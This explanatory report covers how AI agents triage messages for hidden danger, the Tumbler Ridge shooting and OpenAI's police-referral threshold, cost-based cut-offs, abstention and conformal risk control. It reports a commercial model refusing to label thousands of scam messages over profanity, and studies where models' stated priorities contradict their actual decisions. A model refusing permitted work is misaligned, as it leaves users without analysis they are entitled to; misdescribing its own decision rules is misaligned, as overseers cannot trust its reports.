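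### Why indirect threats and hints of self-harm are harder to classify

An explicit threat names an act and a victim in words a classifier can learn. But "It would be a shame if he had trouble getting home on Saturday" contains only ordinary words, and whether it is a threat depends on who wrote it and what has happened between the two people. Hints of self-harm can be just as ambiguous. A player who gives away every item in their account and thanks everyone for the good years may be quitting the game or considering suicide. A filter that looks for violent words will miss this player and flag others who type "I'll kill you" all evening and mean nothing by it.

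More context often helps. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern within or across conversations. Moderators who receive a user's report may see only the lines the user chose to include. But longer text is not a complete solution, at least for chatbots. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports OpenAI's admission that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

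Tests on scam messages give some idea of how much explicit wording matters. The detector in *Scam Shield* (2025), which combines the votes of several models, caught more than 97% of finance, loan and pet-sale scams, where the sender soon mentions a fee or a payment. It caught 73% of romance scams, which tend to begin with friendly conversation. This fits the theory that veiled intentions are harder to detect, but the detector also caught only 77% of lottery scams, which are not subtle. The published scores imply 100% precision for romance scams, but that would happen automatically if that part of the test contained no harmless messages. We therefore can't tell from the scores how many genuine romantic messages the detector would have flagged. The gap between explicit and veiled messages could also be quite different for threats or self-harm.

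The nearest evidence on self-harm is ChatGPT Health's disappearing crisis-line banner, described in the previous section. The banner disappeared even though the danger in that scenario was explicit.

Some messages never receive a label. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam texts that people had posted on Reddit, a commercial model's interface refused to assess 6,149 of 175,430 scam messages because of "inappropriate content" such as profanity. That is only 3.5%, but moderation queues contain a lot of profanity, and the most alarming messages may be the most likely to trigger a refusal. If the organisation's rules treat "no label" as "nothing found", those messages will be handled as routine.

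The label also determines who hears about the danger. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT would direct users with suicidal thoughts to professional help, while conversations about harming someone else would go to human moderators, who could involve the police. A message that hints at both could take either route.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

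In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The system sent the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account that month but did not contact the police because, in O'Leary's words, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning".

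On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people and injured 27, then died by suicide. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) adds that about a dozen employees had reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence scenarios, and that some had recommended contacting the police. The company's leaders decided against it, applying what a spokesperson called a "higher threshold".

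The software flagged this account on a service with hundreds of millions of users, and people reviewed it, but the case fell below the cut-off for calling the police at that second stage. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed the outcome, and a test of the classifier alone would have counted the account as a success. When a case has to pass two stages, their sensitivities multiply. If software flags 90% of dangerous accounts and reviewers refer half of those to the police, the police learn of 45% of them.

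The first stage did fail later, when OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed the attacker's second account. OpenAI discovered that account only after the police released the attacker's name. Banning a user without telling anyone else can leave the company knowing less than before, because the user may continue somewhere unmonitored.

It is still unclear how well this case fits the idea of a buried signal. The conversations were not public when the company explained its decision, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger was plain or only implied. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge has ordered the conversations released in lawsuits brought by victims, their families and the government of British Columbia, so this may soon become clearer.

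### The privacy case for a high cut-off

The reviewers in June 2025 did not know how this case would end, as readers now do. People write to chatbots about violence because they are working on a novel, following the news, frightened, or angry, and very few of them will hurt anyone. Suppose a service has 500 million users and 500 of them are planning an attack (these numbers are invented). A review process that caught all 500 and wrongly reported one in 10,000 of the others would report about 50,500 people to the police, about 99% of them harmless.

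Anyone wrongly named could face a police search, an arrest or a frightening visit from armed officers. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whose conversations OpenAI passed to the FBI, which sent them to the Brazilian authorities. They accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and held him for 54 days. They have since released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The published facts do not establish whether the referral saved a child's life or put a man in jail over half a conversation.

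A low cut-off would also affect people whom nobody reports. Someone troubled by violent thoughts may describe them to a chatbot because it seems private. If users expect the company to call the police, some will stop talking, and the chatbot can't calm them down or suggest where to get help. A political objection is that in many countries the police need legal authority to read private correspondence, and a company that reads it for them and passes on whatever seems suspicious weakens that protection. The danger is greatest where the authorities treat dissent as a threat.

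These are strong reasons not to refer every flagged account. They are weaker once trained people have read a conversation in context and some of them want to call the police, because by then far fewer accounts are involved and the company has already read the private text. But we can't conclude from one terrible outcome that the cut-off was wrong. We would need to know how often reviewers had recommended a referral in similar cases, how often leaders had refused, and what those users went on to do.

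Platforms also have options between calling the police and telling no one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. A mistaken alert to a parent does less harm than a mistaken police visit, so the threshold for alerting parents can reasonably be lower.

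### How OpenAI changed its test

OpenAI's earlier policy allowed a referral when reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes it. The newer test still requires an imminent and credible risk, but reviewers can now find one when the user has only implied the danger and has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account under the new criteria.

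In her letter, sent 16 days after the attack, she dated the work on the criteria to "several months" earlier. The looser criteria were therefore probably in place before the shooting, but too late to affect an account that OpenAI had already reviewed and closed. She does not mention reviewing old cases again. Any organisation that loosens its criteria could do this, starting with the cases that only just fell short of the old ones.

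OpenAI made these changes voluntarily. As of April 2026, The Next Web had found no Canadian law requiring AI companies to report threats. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. No court has ever applied that duty to an AI company, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

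On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so readers can't tell whether the new test increased referrals. As Rijo points out, OpenAI also didn't say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users or conversations they came from. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and supported this with links to two news reports. One was about the Brazilian farmer, who left custody on 13 August after 54 days. He must have been arrested in June, so that referral was made before July.

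OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page already has half-yearly counts of governments' emergency requests for user data, with 28 in the first half of 2026. Similar counts of referrals to police would supply the missing baseline, although a rise could mean either that reviewers caught more plots or that they raised more false alarms. To tell which, readers would need to know how many referrals the police found credible, and how many users hurt someone after reviewers had seen their cases and not referred them. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, but has not committed to including either of those two figures.

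## Setting the cut-off by the cost of each mistake

An agent that escalates a message only when urgency is more likely than not has a cut-off of 50%. This makes sense if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, which they rarely do. An employee who opens a flagged refund request and finds nothing dangerous loses a few minutes, while a scorched charger that nobody follows up on could start a fire. The first of the five options is to estimate how much harm each mistake does and calculate the cut-off from that.

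### Deriving the cut-off

Let p be the probability that a message is urgent, C_miss the cost of leaving an urgent message in the routine pile, and C_false the cost of escalating a message that did not need it. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the agent leaves the message where it is, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If it escalates, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Escalating is cheaper when

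(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss costs 200 and a false escalation costs 5, the cut-off is 5/205, or about 2.4%. Only the 40-to-1 ratio of the costs matters, so they can be in any unit. The 200 is an average over everything that can follow a miss, including the many times when nothing happens.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the standard source for this rule in machine learning. Elkan counts wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs, as well as money, and recommends applying costs to the probabilities a classifier outputs instead of altering its training data. Medicine had an equivalent rule earlier. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who proposed in 1980 that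 doctors treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds harm / (harm + benefit).

Suppose the agent gives the charger message a 6% probability of needing fast action. Over 100 such messages, escalating them all would cost 470 for the 94 false alarms, while sending them all to the refund queue would cost 1,200 for the six misses. The agent should therefore escalate the message, even though it is probably harmless. A 50% cut-off would send it to the refund queue, which would be right 94 times out of 100 but cost more overall.

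The table compares whole systems by applying the same costs to the 1,000 invented messages from the first section, 50 of which are urgent. Two rows use the error rates of GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B on the epilepsy clinic's messages.

| System | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate nothing | 50 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Escalate everything | 0 | 950 | 4,750 |
| GPT-OSS 20B's rates | about 21 | about 48 | about 4,500 |
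| The first section's agent | 10 | 95 | 2,475 |
| GPT-5's rates | 1 | about 200 | about 1,200 |

GPT-OSS 20B raises the fewest false alarms of the three agents, but its mistakes cost almost as much as escalating everything. This comparison counts every false alarm equally, though the two-hundredth probably costs more than the first when the same few people have to read them all.

The cut-off can also vary from message to message. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a genuine payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $5,000 payment if it is above about 2.3%. A bank's routing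 agent could similarly use a lower cut-off for customers who mention larger sums.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. If reading an escalated message costs 5 in staff time, it costs 5 whether or not the message is urgent. Counting that cost in both cases raises the cut-off from 2.4% to 2.5%. The difference is small here but would be larger if the costs of the two mistakes were closer together.

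### More than two queues

Many organisations use several levels of urgency, and placing an urgent message one level too low does less harm than placing it at the bottom. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models in Nigerian primary care, treats triage as a choice among three ordered levels with unequal error costs. A cost matrix lists the cost of each combination of correct and assigned levels. This invented matrix keeps 200 and 5 as the costs of the most extreme mistakes.

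| Agent chooses | Needs attention now | Needs attention today | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate queue | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Same-day queue | 60 | 0 | 2 |
| Routine pile | 200 | 40 | 0 |

For each queue, the agent multiplies each cost in the row by the probability of that level of need and adds up the results. It then chooses the queue with the lowest total. Suppose it estimates that the refill message has a 4% chance of needing attention now, a 16% chance of needing it today, and an 80% chance of being routine. The totals are 4.48 for the immediate queue, 4.00 for the same-day queue, and 14.40 for the routine pile, so the message goes to the same-day queue. If the chance of needing attention now were 6% and the chance of being routine 78%, the immediate queue would have the lowest total, at 4.38 against 5.16 for the same-day queue. A designer could add human review as another row with its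 own costs.

To fill in the matrix, an organisation has to decide how bad a partial miss is. One of the safety scores in *IyawoBench v2.0* counts an emergency as caught unless the model puts it at the lowest level, which is equivalent to entering 0 where the matrix above has 60. ChatGPT Health would have had a perfect score on the clear emergencies by that standard, because its misses were all one level too low.

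The matrix can also show that a queue is useless. If staff clear the same-day queue no faster than the routine pile, its costs for urgent messages should be the same as the routine pile's, 200 and 40. The same-day queue would then never have a lower cost than the routine pile, so the agent should never use it.

### Why small probabilities have to be accurate

The rule needs well-calibrated probabilities, which match how often the event happens. If an agent gives 1,000 messages a 3% probability of urgency, about 30 of them should turn out to be urgent. Estimating 1% when the true probability is 5% doesn't change the agent's decision if the cut-off is 50%, but if the cut-off is 2.4%, the agent leaves messages in the routine pile that it should escalate. Messages with buried signals are likely to get low probabilities like these, because casual wording may leave the agent only slightly suspicious.

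Overconfidence is especially harmful here. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from disease screening in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the cut-off is one third. An overconfident model turns a true probability of 40% into 22.9%, which is below the cut-off, and the benefit of using the rule disappears. This distortion cubes the odds, so it would reduce the charger message's 6% to less than 0.03%. A cut-off set at 2.4% would then catch only messages with a true probability above about 23%.

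Errors can also come from the training data. If half the messages used to train a classifier were urgent, its probabilities are right for a queue with the same share of urgent messages. Elkan shows how to correct them for a different base rate. In a queue where 5% of messages are urgent, a score of 30% from that classifier corresponds to a probability of about 2.2%, just below the cut-off.

Language models are often badly calibrated. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 31 datasets from medicine, finance and other fields. The median calibration error was about 24 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 17 for Llama 3.1 8B. On many datasets, a model's probabilities were consistently too high or consistently too low, even when it ranked the cases well.

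Those models are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 configurations of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, including Claude Fable 5, on the ChatGPT Health vignettes. Most gave poorly calibrated probabilities, but all ranked the cases well. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they gave the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time. That figure is based on only two emergencies, the asthma attack and the ketoacidosis. It fell to between 86% and 94% when the researchers added textbook cases and counted borderline ones as emergencies.

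Models can be better calibrated when they have relevant data to work from. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models estimated how well AI agents would do on cybersecurity tests after seeing other agents' results, with calibration errors of only 1.6 to 4.1 points. A routing agent could similarly receive figures on how often comparable messages turned out to be urgent. But even an error of 1.6 points is large next to a cut-off of 2.4%. *CURA* (2026) also reports that studies of clinical language models mostly measure ranking, with little attention to calibration, so medicine offers less evidence than one might expect.

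Models also use very few different numbers to state their confidence. The six models in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) could choose any whole number from 0 to 100, but each used only 15 to 28 of them, and its three most common numbers made up more than 78% of its answers. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) found that stated confidence typically offered only six distinct levels at which to set a cut-off. If an agent gives most routine messages a 5% chance of being urgent, a cut-off of 2.4% escalates nearly all of them, and a cut-off of 6% escalates none.

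Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six of Sun and colleagues' tests. Combining ten queries per message raised the typical number of levels to 228, but it cost ten times as much and sometimes made strong models rank worse. About two thirds of the cases in their datasets were positive, so the tests did not cover the rare events that matter most in routing.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) describes a way to set the cut-off that needs the agent to rank messages well but doesn't rely on its stated probabilities. The organisation tries each possible cut-off on messages that people have already reviewed, adds up 200 for every miss and 5 for every false alarm, and keeps the cut-off with the lowest total. If the agent's scores are too low, the best cut-off might be 0.5%. Yamin and colleagues suggest that hospitals do this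 with a modest sample of their own cases.

Finding enough urgent messages is difficult. If 1% of messages are urgent, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten, and missing one adds as much to the total as 40 false alarms. Few of the ten may contain buried signs of urgency, so the chosen cut-off could suit plainly worded emergencies but be too high for buried ones. The organisation would also have to repeat the exercise whenever it changed the model or the mix of messages changed.

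### Telling the model what mistakes cost

A simpler approach would be to put the costs in the prompt and let the model decide. Yamin and colleagues tried this in their triage study, with cost ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary visits. Lowering the cut-off alone would normally produce more false alarms, so the instruction may also have made the model's decisions more consistent with its own estimates.

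GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratios when they answered with little or no reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios, such as the 40 to 1 a router might use. When no ratio was stated, the models' decisions implied quite different ratios, so an organisation that changes its model may also change its cut-off without knowing it.

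Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had less encouraging results in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, where they gave four models the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a deferred decision in medical diagnosis. The models usually adjusted their decisions in the right direction, but some adjusted too much and others too little. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The models also described their own priorities poorly. The costs they said they were using matched between 24% and 60% of their decisions, while costs inferred from their behaviour matched 61% to 82%. Asking an agent how it weighs its mistakes therefore cannot replace checking its decisions.

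Small changes in how the costs are worded can also matter. Liu and colleagues gave four older open models the records of 768 patients and asked them to rate each patient's diabetes risk as high or low. The prompts stated the costs of a miss and a false alarm in either an original sentence or one of two equivalent paraphrases. Raising the cost of a miss should produce more "high" ratings, and raising the cost of a false alarm should produce fewer. Both happened in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording, which were the two larger models with the original sentence. None of the models could reason before answering, which may explain some of the failures.

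*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) examines six small models of the kind an organisation might run on its own computers. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same response. Mentioning the costs of mistakes also changed the stated probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the evidence was the same. Step-by-step reasoning cut contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models. Fine-tuning also helped.

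Describing the cut-off in words is even riskier. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that language models assign higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative expressions of likelihood. A model told to escalate "unless danger is very unlikely" might therefore leave more messages in the routine pile than the prompt writer intended.

It is safer to ask the model for a probability, without mentioning how serious each mistake would be, and have ordinary software compare the answer with the cut-off. The software applies the same rule every time, and the organisation can change the cut-off without rewriting the prompt. This may lose some information. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that models' decisions can reflect things their stated probabilities leave out, though the loss was small for the strongest models.

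### Who decides what a missed emergency costs

Yamin and colleagues point out that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight could reasonably want different cut-offs. The people who set the cost of a mistake may not be the ones it harms. A shop pays for the time its staff spend on false alarms, but a missed warning could lead to a fire in a customer's home. If the shop counts only its own losses, it will set the cost of a miss too low.

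Every cut-off implies how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, even though some people will object to putting a price on an emergency. A cut-off of 50% implies that a missed emergency is no worse than a false alarm, and a cut-off of 10% implies that it is nine times worse. An organisation that doesn't want to name a price can instead decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more emergency. If the answer is 40, the cut-off is 1/41, the same 2.4% as before. Managers, staff and the people who send the messages can all have an opinion on how many false alarms are acceptable.

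Their answers may still be far apart. The table shows what happens if the estimated cost of a miss is too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Cost of a miss | Cut-off | False alarms accepted per emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 4 |
| 200 | 2.4% | 40 |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 400 |

The agent would escalate the charger message, which has a 6% probability of being urgent, under either of the two higher costs but not under the lowest. All three cut-offs are well below 50%, so the default would be too high even if the estimated cost were far off. The staff's workload is much less certain, because many ordinary messages could have probabilities between 0.25% and 20%.

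Underestimating the cost of a missed urgent message is more expensive than overestimating it. Suppose the organisation uses an estimate of 200. If the true cost is 20, the worst result is some unnecessary escalations at 5 each. If the true cost is 2,000, the agent will leave a message with a 2% probability of being urgent in the routine pile at an expected cost of 40, when escalating it would have cost 4.90. When the true cost is uncertain, the rule uses the average of the plausible values. If 20, 200 and 2,000 seem equally likely, the average is 740 and the cut-off is about 0.7%. This favours a high estimate, provided that staff can read the extra messages without becoming slower or less careful.

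Security teams face the same choice when software sorts their alerts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) assumes that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a cut-off of 9.1%. In its tests with two conventional classifiers, the expected cost rose quickly as the cut-off increased, because the classifiers missed more attacks.

### Messages scored near zero

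A lower cut-off helps only if the agent has noticed some sign of danger. Suppose an agent sees a 0.1% chance that the customer who wrote "please cancel my next delivery, those pills and I don't get along" is in danger. If a false alarm still costs 5, a miss would have to cost about 5,000 before the rule escalated the message. If 60,000 ordinary cancellations had the same score, no cut-off could separate this message from them, and staff would have to read all of them or none.

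Changing the cut-off trades misses for false alarms but does not improve the agent's ability to tell urgent messages from routine ones. It seems that no cut-off could have prevented some of ChatGPT Health's misses. Yamin and colleagues found that, at the same rate of false alarms, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have allowed, and that no single weighting of misses against false alarms could close that gap.

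An organisation can check which problem it has by looking up the scores of emergencies that the agent filed as routine. If most scored 1% or 2%, a lower cut-off would have caught them, and the organisation can calculate how many more routine requests it would also have flagged. If most scored close to zero, the agent needs to read the messages better or get more information from the sender.

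## Handing doubtful messages to a person

With a cut-off, the agent sends every message to either the fast queue or the routine pile, even messages it can hardly judge. The second option also lets the agent abstain, which means it leaves a message unsorted and passes the decision to a person.

An agent that can hand doubtful messages to a person doesn't have to be right about everything. Most messages to a shop ask where a parcel is or how to return a pair of shoes, and an agent can sort those without help. If it hands over the unclear ones, staff spend their time where their judgement matters. A person can see within seconds that a scorched charger is more than an ordinary refund, and can then look up the order or phone the customer. Staff can also count and read the messages the agent handed over, which shows them some of its weaknesses.

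*ConfTriage* (2026) is a system for judging whether lung nodules are cancerous. Its language model settled 76.5% of cases alone and passed the rest to a specialist model. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) describes a pipeline that was useful because it separated the cases software could settle from those that needed human review, although it did not predict more accurately than simpler methods.

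### Chow's rule with three actions

The standard rule for abstention is Chow's, from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). It compares expected losses, as the previous section's cut-off does, but adds abstention as a third action. In the simplest version, every mistake has a loss of 1 and passing a case on has a loss of c. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the system should then abstain when the probability that a message is urgent is between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it abstains between 20% and 80%.

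The band is lopsided when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that a miss still costs 200 and a false escalation 5, and that a quick human look costs 0.5 and always leads to the right decision. With p as the probability of urgency, the routine pile again costs 200p and the fast queue 5(1 − p). The look is cheaper than the routine pile when

200p > 0.5, so p > 0.25%,

and cheaper than the fast queue when

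5(1 − p) > 0.5, so p < 90%.

| Probability of urgency | Routine pile | Fast queue | Human look | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5.00 | 0.50 | Routine pile |
| 1% | 2.00 | 4.95 | 0.50 | Human look |
| 6% (the charger message) | 12.00 | 4.70 | 0.50 | Human look |
| 50% | 100.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | Human look |
| 95% | 190.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Fast queue |

Reviewers' mistakes narrow the band of probabilities in which a message should go to a person. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one urgent message in 20, the expected loss from a review is 0.5 + 10p, and the band shrinks to between 0.26% and 30%. If they dismiss one in five, the upper edge falls to 10%, while the lower edge barely moves. Likely emergencies should therefore go straight to the fast queue, where nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Slow reviews are another reason to send them there directly. *Where Do Apparent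 LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes a model that hedged about an emergency. A clinician read the answer as a deferral and judged it inappropriate because the patient needed a definite urgent recommendation.

At these costs, having a person look at all 1,000 messages in the earlier example would cost 500, less than half the total for an agent with GPT-5's error rates. Even if the reviewers missed one urgent message in 20, the total would be only 1,000. An organisation that could have people check every message at a cost of 0.5 each would not need a routing agent. Most can't, so the 0.5 figure holds only until the reviewers run out of time.

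When a person can't check every doubtful message, the agent should send the ones where a check reduces expected loss the most. The reduction is the expected loss of the next-best action, minus 0.5 for the check itself. That is 4.20 for the charger message, 2.00 for a message with a 50% probability, and 0.50 for one with a 0.5% probability. The reduction is largest at 2.4%, the two-way cut-off from the previous section, because the fast queue and the routine pile have the same expected loss there.

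A designer can also limit handovers during training. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, trained an emergency triage model to decide or defer, penalizing under-triage more than over-triage. They also penalized the model for deciding fewer than a target share of cases. Otherwise it could have avoided the triage penalties by reporting low confidence in every case.

### Setting a limit on the miss rate

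Chow's rule, like the two-way cut-off, needs accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites experiments in which the rule performed badly when the estimates were far off. An edge at 0.25% requires especially accurate estimates, and a language model that answers in whole percentages can't express that value.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, does not need accurate probabilities. It works with any score that the agent gives to messages. The organisation collects messages that it knows were urgent and decides what share of urgent messages it is willing to miss. The method then picks the highest cut-off that satisfies

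(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit,

where n is the number of known urgent messages and a miss is one that scores below the cut-off. New messages below the cut-off go to the routine pile, and people look at the rest.

With 199 known urgent messages and a limit of 5%, the cut-off may miss at most nine. The method also counts the next urgent message as a miss, because nobody knows its score yet, which makes at most 10 misses among 200 messages. If the new message is the same kind as the other 199, it is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance that it is one of the misses is at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

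The method doesn't work with small samples. With 18 known urgent messages, a cut-off that missed none of them would still give 1/19, or 5.3%, and the method would fall back on its most cautious setting, which sends every message to a person. Even 199 urgent messages would be hard to collect, because an organisation where 1% of messages are urgent would have to label about 20,000 messages to find them.

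The 5% is also an average over all the samples the organisation might have drawn. For any one sample of 199, the true miss rate has a nearly even chance of being above 5%, but it would rarely be above 8%.

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, used a stricter method, which stays within its limit with 95% confidence. Their system keeps a heart-rhythm alarm, suppresses it, or defers it for review. They required that at most 5% of suppressed alarms be genuine, and the system suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones. This needed 1,661 labelled alarms, and the system could meet a 2% limit in only one run. If no policy met the limit, the system suppressed nothing.

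An inbox needs a limit on the share of urgent messages that the agent misses, which conformal risk control can provide. Syed and Yasaei instead limited the share of genuine alarms among those suppressed, which for an inbox would be the share of urgent messages in the routine pile. If only 5% of all messages are urgent, an agent that flagged nothing would meet a 5% limit of that kind. The heart alarms showed the same problem, even though 29% of them were genuine. In a larger set of tests, a 10% limit let the system silence 690 of 4,323 genuine alarms, or 16%.

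### Why new phrasing breaks the limit

All of this assumes that future urgent messages resemble the known ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) says informally that the sample has to be representative of the new case. But inboxes change as customers buy new products, players invent slang, and scammers find new stories. Suppose 10% of next year's urgent messages use phrasing that isn't in the sample, and the agent misses half of them. Even if it still misses only 5% of the others, its overall miss rate rises to 9.5%.

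The sample may also be unrepresentative. An organisation knows that its 199 messages were urgent because someone noticed, so the sample omits emergencies that everyone overlooked, which are the most likely to contain buried signals.

A representative sample can hide the problem as well. If 10 of the 199 messages contain buried signals and the agent misses nine of those 10, it still meets the 5% limit as long as it catches all the others. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to enforce several limits at once, by calculating a cut-off for each limit and using the most cautious one. An organisation could therefore set a separate limit for buried signals, but at 5% it would need at least 19 known examples.

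An agent could also hand over messages that look unlike the sample. *KMM-CP* (2026) suggests this for health care, where a model could defer unfamiliar cases to clinicians and keep its guarantee for the familiar ones. This could help a routing agent with a message in an unexpected language or about a product launched last week. It would do little for the cancellation message described earlier, which hints at a side effect but looks like thousands of ordinary ones.

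### Confident misses

The main objection to relying on handovers is that abstention, like a lower cut-off, helps only if the agent notices that something may be wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two conditions for abstaining: ambiguity, when more than one label could fit, and novelty, when the case is unlike the training data. A message with a buried signal may meet neither condition. The refill message is clearly a refill request, and the agent has seen many of those, so it can label the message "routine" with high confidence, and then no reviewer sees it.

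In a medical example from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a patient with heart disease mentioned chest tightness alongside poor sleep, restless legs and family worries, and asked whether it was really anxiety. The model's reply described the symptoms as "very consistent with anxiety". It listed new or severe chest pain as a reason to seek urgent care only further down, as general advice. Clinicians confirmed this was a triage mistake.

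Evidence is mixed on whether models are less confident when they make serious mistakes. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, gave models simulated triage conversations based on real emergency visits and asked them to choose one of five urgency levels. A severe miss meant placing a patient who belonged in one of the two most urgent levels in one of the two least urgent. Most models with enough severe misses to compare were about as confident in those answers as in their correct ones, or more so. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made severe misses, so a handover rule based on confidence could catch some of their misses. But lower confidence on average doesn't mean that every miss falls below the handover threshold.

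Disagreement between two models is another possible sign of doubt. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this on 300 questions that patients had sent to a medical website. The system accepted a label if both models chose it and otherwise sent the question to a person. Across five pairs of models, 32% to 43% of the questions went to a person. The table shows how often the accepted labels were right.

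| Label both models chose | Questions per pair | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 47 to 75 | 91% to 98% |
| Routine appointment | 35 to 61 | 54% to 63% |
| Urgent review within 24 to 48 hours | 57 to 66 | 24% to 27% |
| Emergency | 18 to 28 | 45% to 56% |

Agreement was therefore reliable for self-care but not for urgent review. Most of the wrong "urgent" labels must have been false alarms, because the test contained only 26 emergencies and each pair had correctly agreed on at least nine of them. The wrong self-care labels, between one and seven per pair, matter more for patient safety. None of those messages was an emergency, since the best models never placed an emergency below urgent review. Zhou and Li conclude that a clinic might eventually accept agreed self-care labels automatically, with audits, while people continue to check anything urgent.

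That is encouraging for plainly worded messages, but the test probably contained few buried signals. To find enough emergencies, Zhou and Li searched partly for phrases such as "can't breathe" and "crushing chest pain". When looking for likely self-care questions, they excluded messages with words such as "severe" or "chest pain", so some of the hardest cases may have been left out. Two researchers, neither described as a clinician, decided the correct labels.

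Two models can also share a weakness. If each misses 10% of urgent messages and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of urgent messages will get past both. If the same casual phrasing causes both to make mistakes, they could miss the same 10%, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look more reliable.

### What happens when nobody decides

A message handed to a person enters another queue, and the designer has to decide what the system does if nobody there acts. A bad choice can leave an urgent message unanswered even though the agent was right to hand it over.

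| Event | Default that can lose the message | Safer default |
|---|---|---|
| The model times out or returns no valid label | File it as routine | Try again once, then send it to a reviewer |
| The agent can't read the message, such as a photo or voice note | Label it "other" | Send it to a reviewer, marked as unread |
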